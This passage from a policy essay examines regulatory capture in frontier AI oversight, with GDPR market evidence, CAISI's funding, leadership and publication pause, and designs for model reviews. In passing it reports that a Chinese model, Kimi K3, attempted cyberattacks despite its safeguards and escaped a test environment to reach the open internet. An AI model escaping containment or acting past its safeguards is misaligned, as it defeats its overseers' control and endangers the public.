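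A rule that applies only above a threshold could still help one large developer handicap another. Both may be well above the threshold, but a company that already employs safety researchers and outside testers can comply more cheaply than a rival that has neither. Salop and Scheffman cite a similar explanation of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage agreement hurt firms that relied heavily on labour more than larger firms that relied on machines. Anthropic might therefore gain from audits that force a less careful competitor to spend more. The public could gain too, because such a rule is meant to make careless developers spend more on safety.

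Salop and Scheffman also show that a rule that raises every company's costs equally can increase an industry's profits if newcomers find it hard to enter and customers have few alternatives, since prices may then rise by more than average costs. Frontier AI is clearly hard to enter, but customers have some alternatives as long as cheap open models are only a few months behind.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

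The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a partial test of how a demanding technology law affects competition. It took effect on May 25, 2018, and limits how companies collect, use and share personal data. Companies outside Europe must also comply if they serve people there.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement, hosting and similar services. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites in Europe and North America, using a connection that made them look like French users. Their software recorded which vendors each site contacted. It initially found more than 375,000 links between sites and vendors.

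One week after the law took effect, websites had 15 per cent fewer links to vendors. About three-quarters of this drop happened within two days of the deadline, so the law almost certainly caused most of it. Websites were more likely to keep the leading vendors, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The change was greatest in advertising, where links fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by 25.3 per cent.

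Most of these effects were temporary. By the end of 2018, the number of links and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, however, links were still 6 per cent lower and concentration 6.3 per cent higher. The rebound is harder to interpret than the initial drop because websites had been adding vendors for years, and the researchers had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have decided they could safely ignore the rules.

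*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased. Websites with mainly non-European audiences reduced their use of vendors too, although the law did not bind them, so a strict rule can change a market beyond its legal reach.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger effects among mobile apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, which suggests that the missing apps included some that many people would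 have used. They estimated that the lower rate of entry would reduce the value that consumers get from apps by 32 per cent in the long run.

They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens and 48 per cent of additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey did not include developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage.

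But the law may not have caused all of the disappearances. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that the study has no control group and omits an important variable, so it probably overestimates the number of apps that left because of the law. For example, if Google had removed low-quality apps at about the same time, a simple before-and-after comparison would include those losses in the law's effect. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, because the law applies worldwide to anyone who handles Europeans' data. Their figures also cover the number of apps, not market share, and thousands of little-used apps could disappear without noticeably increasing the largest companies' share.

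These results may not apply to frontier AI. The privacy law covered small firms as well as large ones, while the main American safety laws cover only a few large developers. Its fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with €50 million in revenue could in theory lose 40 per cent of it. The law also restricted personal data, which many app developers and advertising firms needed to earn money, whereas an audit of dangerous capabilities does not affect most of an AI developer's business. An individual can build an app cheaply, but a newcomer to frontier AI needs billions of dollars before any compliance costs.

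The European evidence is more relevant to small companies that adapt existing models, if legislators impose duties on them too. It also suggests that a large supplier can gain even without lower compliance costs. Johnson and colleagues think websites may have preferred large vendors partly because they expected those vendors to comply better, which would reduce the websites' own legal risk. Banks and hospitals could choose AI suppliers for the same reason.

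### Small and open-model developers under the August framework

The White House's unpublished framework of August 2026 could protect large AI companies from competitors, although it imposes no compulsory costs. The framework excludes open models, so their developers avoid the delay and staff access limits of a review. Nolan reports that some observers think this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But the exemption could also leave these companies without the "government-approved" status that customers may want, and some developers weren't sure whether they could submit an open model even if they wanted to.

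A developer should want a government review if customers value it enough to make up for the delay. Suppose a small company earns $60 million a year and a review would delay its product by a month, costing it $5 million. If the review would raise sales by 15 per cent, the company would gain $9 million a year and should volunteer. If it would raise sales by only 5 per cent, or $3 million a year, the company should stay exempt if it expects to replace the product within a year. Letting open-model developers choose would suit both kinds of company, provided the government had enough staff to review everyone who applied.

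The status may not be worth much. The framework is private, so a customer cannot easily tell what a review tested or whether the model did well. Many customers choose open models because they are cheaper or can run on the customers' own computers, and these customers might not care about a review. But a federal agency or a defence contractor could easily make review a condition of buying. Smaller developers would then face a requirement that no published rule contains, and they might have no way to meet it.

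The exemption affects national security as well as competition. If the government later extended the scheme only to American open models, it could handicap their developers against Chinese rivals such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI without doing much to limit access to dangerous capabilities.

### Is the risk of capture a reason not to regulate?

The risk of capture makes a rule less attractive, but the rule may still be worth adopting. Suppose an audit law that works as intended would prevent $2 billion of harm and cost $300 million, partly by weakening competition. If large companies captured it, it would prevent only $200 million of harm and cost $600 million. The law is worth $1.7 billion if it works and minus $400 million if companies capture it, so it is worth adopting unless the chance of capture exceeds about 81 per cent. If the working version would prevent only $500 million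 of harm, that threshold falls to about 33 per cent.

This calculation compares the law with doing nothing, as if doing nothing carried no risk. An analyst who counts the risk that Anthropic will bend an audit law in its own favour should also count the risk that other companies will use their influence to prevent any law. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can use warnings about capture to defeat regulation it dislikes. Both Sacks, through his investments, and Anthropic have interests at stake, but that doesn't make his warning false or its safety concerns insincere.

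Kahn answers Sacks with the example of restaurants. San Francisco regulates them closely and still has more than 3,000. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but he thinks the public is better off with food safety laws than without them. The comparison is useful but limited, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Regulation could close a few dozen of a city's thousands of restaurants without much harm to diners, but losing one of half a dozen frontier developers would noticeably reduce competition.

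## What could limit capture of executive decisions?

Companies influence executive decisions because officials talk with them privately, may want jobs with them later, know less than they do about the technology, and can grant or refuse individual requests. Each of these problems has remedies, but most also make officials slower, less informed or less able to act on what they learn.

### Published criteria and records of contact

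Private favours are harder to arrange if officials have to publish their criteria in advance and explain each decision. In June 2026 the government and the industry had no agreed standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. A source told Axios that such a standard might have made the export controls on Anthropic's models unnecessary. Officials could publish a scale that accounts for how much skill a jailbreak requires, how much damage it allows and whether other public models have the same weakness. With such a scale in place, they would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws.

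The tariff exemptions of Trump's first term provide some evidence that openness helps limit capture. Fotak and colleagues found political favouritism in the scheme for Chinese goods but not in the one for steel and aluminium, where the Commerce Department published applications. But the department's own Office of Inspector General warned in *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) that a lack of transparency in the steel and aluminium scheme created an appearance of improper influence. According to the journalist Andrea Shalal, the auditors found that officials ran an unofficial appeals process, changed their review criteria after talking to a company that had objected to a decision, and failed to fully document more than 100 meetings and phone calls. The final audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021),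 added that officials had relied on incomplete and inaccurate information.

Publication may have limited favouritism in that scheme despite the private meetings. But some companies may have gained from those meetings in ways that Fotak and colleagues could not detect from their figures on political spending. In either case, the public learned about the meetings only because auditors could inspect the department's files.

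If the government publishes its criteria, developers may train their models to pass a known test without making them safer, and attackers may learn what the government has failed to check. Officials can reduce both problems by publishing the grading scale and keeping the test questions secret, as examiners do. It is harder to prevent companies from shaping the criteria, because their engineers will probably know more than anyone else involved.

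A public log of officials' contacts with companies would help outsiders see who had tried to influence a decision. Officials could list the date, the people involved and the decision discussed, and publish the log a month later. It would have shown which companies called senior officials just before the June export controls. The log would have few drawbacks, although a company might hesitate to report a rival's security flaw if its own name would appear. Officials could withhold the technical details of a warning but still disclose that a competitor had given it.

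The best objection is that the logs would miss the most important conversations. Congress can require agencies to keep them, but it would have much more trouble regulating whom the president calls. David Sacks did not hold a post as AI adviser when he called Trump about the May order, so a log that covered only company employees might have missed that call too.

### Giving officials less to give away

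Officials can do fewer favours for companies if the law limits what they can decide. In Laffont and Tirole's model, when a legislature makes policy depend less on an agency's report, companies have less reason to influence the agency, but the government also responds less to what the agency discovers.

Suppose every new model gets a 30-day review, which officials can extend by 60 days. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $500 million, so an extension would cost it $1 billion. Suppose also that one model in 20 has a flaw that takes 60 days to fix and would otherwise cause $4 billion of harm. Delaying that model saves a net $3 billion, or $150 million per model reviewed. But if officials also impose the same delay on sound models in more than 15 per cent of reviews, by mistake or to punish a company, the power to extend reviews does more harm than good. The real threshold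 is probably higher, because some of the delayed developer's lost revenue would go to rivals and would not be a loss to society.

A fixed 30-day limit would remove the threat of a longer delay, but officials who found a dangerous flaw on the last day could do nothing about it. A better compromise might be to allow extensions only if officials give written reasons and a judge or a second agency agrees within a few days. Any appeal needs its own deadline, since Anthropic waited more than five months for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

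Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose licences based on independent audits. A licence would count as approved if officials did not act within a set time. They take this rule from American merger law, under which companies can normally complete a merger after a waiting period unless the government intervenes. They also want Congress to hold export controls on models to the same standards as the rest of the law. Otherwise, they argue, officials could ignore the new process and send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The Brookings Institution, which published the article, discloses that Google is one of its donors.

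Automatic approval protects companies from officials who delay a decision to gain leverage, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the reviewing agency short of staff. If the agency can examine only half the models it receives, the other half are approved without review. Lobbying against the agency's budget then becomes a cheap way to weaken the law.

### Cooling-off periods and outside groups

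Cooling-off periods temporarily bar former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. They are meant to reduce the value of personal connections, which the study of former Senate staff found to be considerable. Federal law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year. But these officials can still take industry jobs and advise their employers behind the scenes, so the hope of such a job may influence them as much as it would without the ban.

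Longer bans would make it harder to hire experts, and the government already has few. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist, told Axios that fewer than 1 per cent of people with doctorates in AI go into government. A two-year ban would be especially unattractive in AI, where technical knowledge goes out of date quickly.

Other rules deal with the ties to AI companies that people bring to the job. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests several for private bodies that would inspect developers. Staff could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, people who had recently worked for a frontier developer could be barred from the board, and the law could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. Government testers could follow similar rules. Clear rules would also make it harder to use a conflict of interest as a pretext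 for removing someone.

Many of these remedies, including limiting discretion, rotating staff and giving one agency several industries to oversee, reduce the danger of capture but also make it harder for officials and companies to cooperate. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Tripartism* (1991) that officials and companies can solve problems without going to court when they deal with each other often and have room to compromise, but that the same conditions encourage capture and corruption.

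Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role. A group would see the regulator's information, take part in negotiations and have the same power as the regulator to sue a company. In AI policy, a representative with a security clearance could have read the White House's unpublished testing framework and compared it with the companies' edits. Officials and companies could still cooperate, but they would know that someone else was watching and could object.

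*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Public interest groups have donors and aims of their own. Some, such as Public First Action, take money from AI companies, so a seat meant for the public could go to an ally of one developer. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an environmental group benefits when the agency hides what it knows. Requiring groups to disclose their donors and letting rivals compete for the role would help, but a group that had to keep secrets could not easily show its supporters that it was doing a good job.

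### What happened to CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was meant to give the government its own knowledge of frontier models. It has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But it depends on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, and no company or agency has to follow its advice.

CAISI's funding is also small. In 2026 it had about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

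The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan. It spoke to members of AI testing organisations, estimated how many people each task would require, and compared the results with staffing at similar bodies. It put the full cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, then added support staff, contractors and computing power. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The estimate is rough, partly because IFP applied a single salary to everyone, but other proposals are in the same range, including the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* and a figure from Representative Jay Obernolte that FedScoop reported.

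| Funding for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Available in 2026 | About $15 million |
| Ceiling in a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for the full set of tasks | $84 million |
| Obernolte's estimate, reported by FedScoop | Nearly $100 million |
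| FAS's estimate for an expanded centre | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set it up |

Public money makes a tester less dependent on the companies it tests. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation that would let industry and philanthropists help fund some of CAISI's activities, such as fellowships and partnerships. That could bring in money faster than Congress would, but some of it might come from the developers whose models CAISI examines. The foundation would at least need to disclose its donors and keep them out of decisions about tests.

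CAISI had leadership problems that more money would not have solved. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST head Arvind Raman took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

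The public also began to learn less about CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, said CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally.

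The pause was not complete. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Representative Ro Khanna cited the assessment in an August letter to the commerce secretary, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). But he complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had told it to study them.

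In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) cited two former officials, who did not want to be named, as saying that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

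### Is independence from industry enough?

There is no public evidence that AI companies asked for any of these changes. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the reported pause, and later asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. A company could have selfish reasons to support CAISI, since it cannot block a release and its experts might restrain more alarmed officials. But OpenAI's support makes it harder to blame the pause on the industry as a whole. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, political interference that no company sought is not capture.

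Companies can still benefit from capturing the decisions made after testing. If CAISI's findings go only to the White House, a company that persuades a few people there can have an unwelcome result ignored, and nobody outside will know. The White House can also use a bad result to threaten a company it dislikes. ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or play down CAISI's findings to please the industry. A tester therefore needs some protection from political direction even if it takes no money from companies.

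Being close to the head of government can have benefits. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. CAISI reportedly tested Anthropic's model days before officials forced the model offline, but the test results seem to have had little effect on that decision. Testing staff based in the White House might have more influence, and perhaps a larger budget.

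Making an agency independent of the president can also make it easier to capture, because a president has to answer to voters, while a little-known board may deal mainly with the industry it oversees. The Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the closest American fit for Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, was an independent commission.

Congress also has less power to create such independence than it used to. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. A law that made CAISI's director hard to dismiss would therefore probably fail in court.

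Congress could protect CAISI's work even if it cannot protect the director's job. It could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with secret details removed, and let outsiders sue if CAISI failed to do so. It could also require CAISI to send the full results to congressional committees at the same time as the White House. These rules would make it harder for a president to hide the results of a good test, though a president could still appoint a director who ran weak ones.

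### Three ways to organise reviews

Congress could give CAISI a firm legal basis, leave reviews to the security agencies, or let private organisations certify developers under government supervision. The table compares the risks.

| Design | Who could capture or misuse it | How outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency under statute | Developers with superior expertise, industries that AI threatens, or the White House | Missing reports, or results that conflict with those of other testers |
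| Security agencies | Military suppliers, or officials who want access to a model or dislike its developer | Court cases, leaks and investigations by Congress or inspectors general |
| Private certifiers | The developers that choose between them | Developers moving to the most lenient certifier, or repeated accidents among its clients |

A civilian agency is the easiest kind for outsiders to check, provided it has to publish its work. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's current role into law and require a study of whether it should leave NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to another department because CAISI may have to delay a profitable product, which could conflict with the Commerce Department's main mission of economic growth.

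Ball thinks a central regulator would attract pressure from many groups besides AI companies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby it to slow down products that threaten their work. He argues that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, rather than leave them to a technical agency. This is a good reason to limit an agency to specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a weaker reason to have no agency, since the same groups can lobby the White House.

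Security agencies can use secret intelligence and test models on classified networks, but they also want to use the models themselves. An agency that finds a way to make a model attack computers might prefer to keep the method for its own operations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the danger of letting one department both review and buy models, since it could offer a quick review in return for better contract terms. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a trade because the department could classify most of the evidence.

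Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private certifiers, and developers could choose whether to join and which certifier to use. Each certifier would set safety standards and audit its clients every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified model could not sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects private bodies to recruit faster and use new technology sooner than a government agency. He also thinks companies would share more information with private bodies because they would worry less about regulators using it against them. CAISI's small budget supports his warning that Congress may create a regulator and then fail to fund it.

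Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of all its clients. A careful developer would then avoid a certifier that tolerated careless clients. But the threat may not be credible in such a small industry. If five of the six largest developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence for one client's failure would expose all five to lawsuits, so the commission might look for a reason not to do it.

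The protection from lawsuits would also make failures harder to discover, because victims could not sue to force companies to hand over internal documents. Congress could make up for this by requiring certifiers to publish their audits and report accidents. The commission would need scrutiny too, since the president would appoint some of its members and others would be serving officials.

### The case for keeping some discretion

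Stricter rules are not always safer, because AI can change faster than Congress can amend a law. Ball cites rules that identified powerful models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Developers then learned to improve models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and many of the thresholds would have missed the improved models. Officials with some discretion could have brought those models under the rules within weeks.

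Some dangers also appear without warning. Khanna's letter reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. An official facing a similar event may have to act before anyone can hold a hearing. If the evidence comes from a spy or an intercepted message, a full public explanation could reveal the source.

Discretion can also make mistakes easier to correct. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process" and said both sides would learn from it. He had good reason to be polite, because he had just been given what was in practice permission to release the model widely. But officials did lift the June restrictions within weeks. A badly written statute could have kept them in place for years, and a statute that companies had captured would be just as hard to remove.

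Close contact with companies can also improve decisions. Reiss (2012) points out that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm and argues that scholars should study when these relationships serve the public instead of simply accusing agencies of capture. A developer's engineers may be the only people who can tell officials whether a proposed fix would work.

These arguments are strongest for emergencies and much weaker for routine reviews, where officials have time to publish criteria and give reasons. Congress could let officials block a model immediately but make the order expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. The judge could hear secret evidence in private, and the government could publish its reasons later. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works similarly. It has rejected very few applications, partly because it usually hears only the government's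 side. A court for AI emergencies should therefore also hear from the developer, through a lawyer with a security clearance if necessary.
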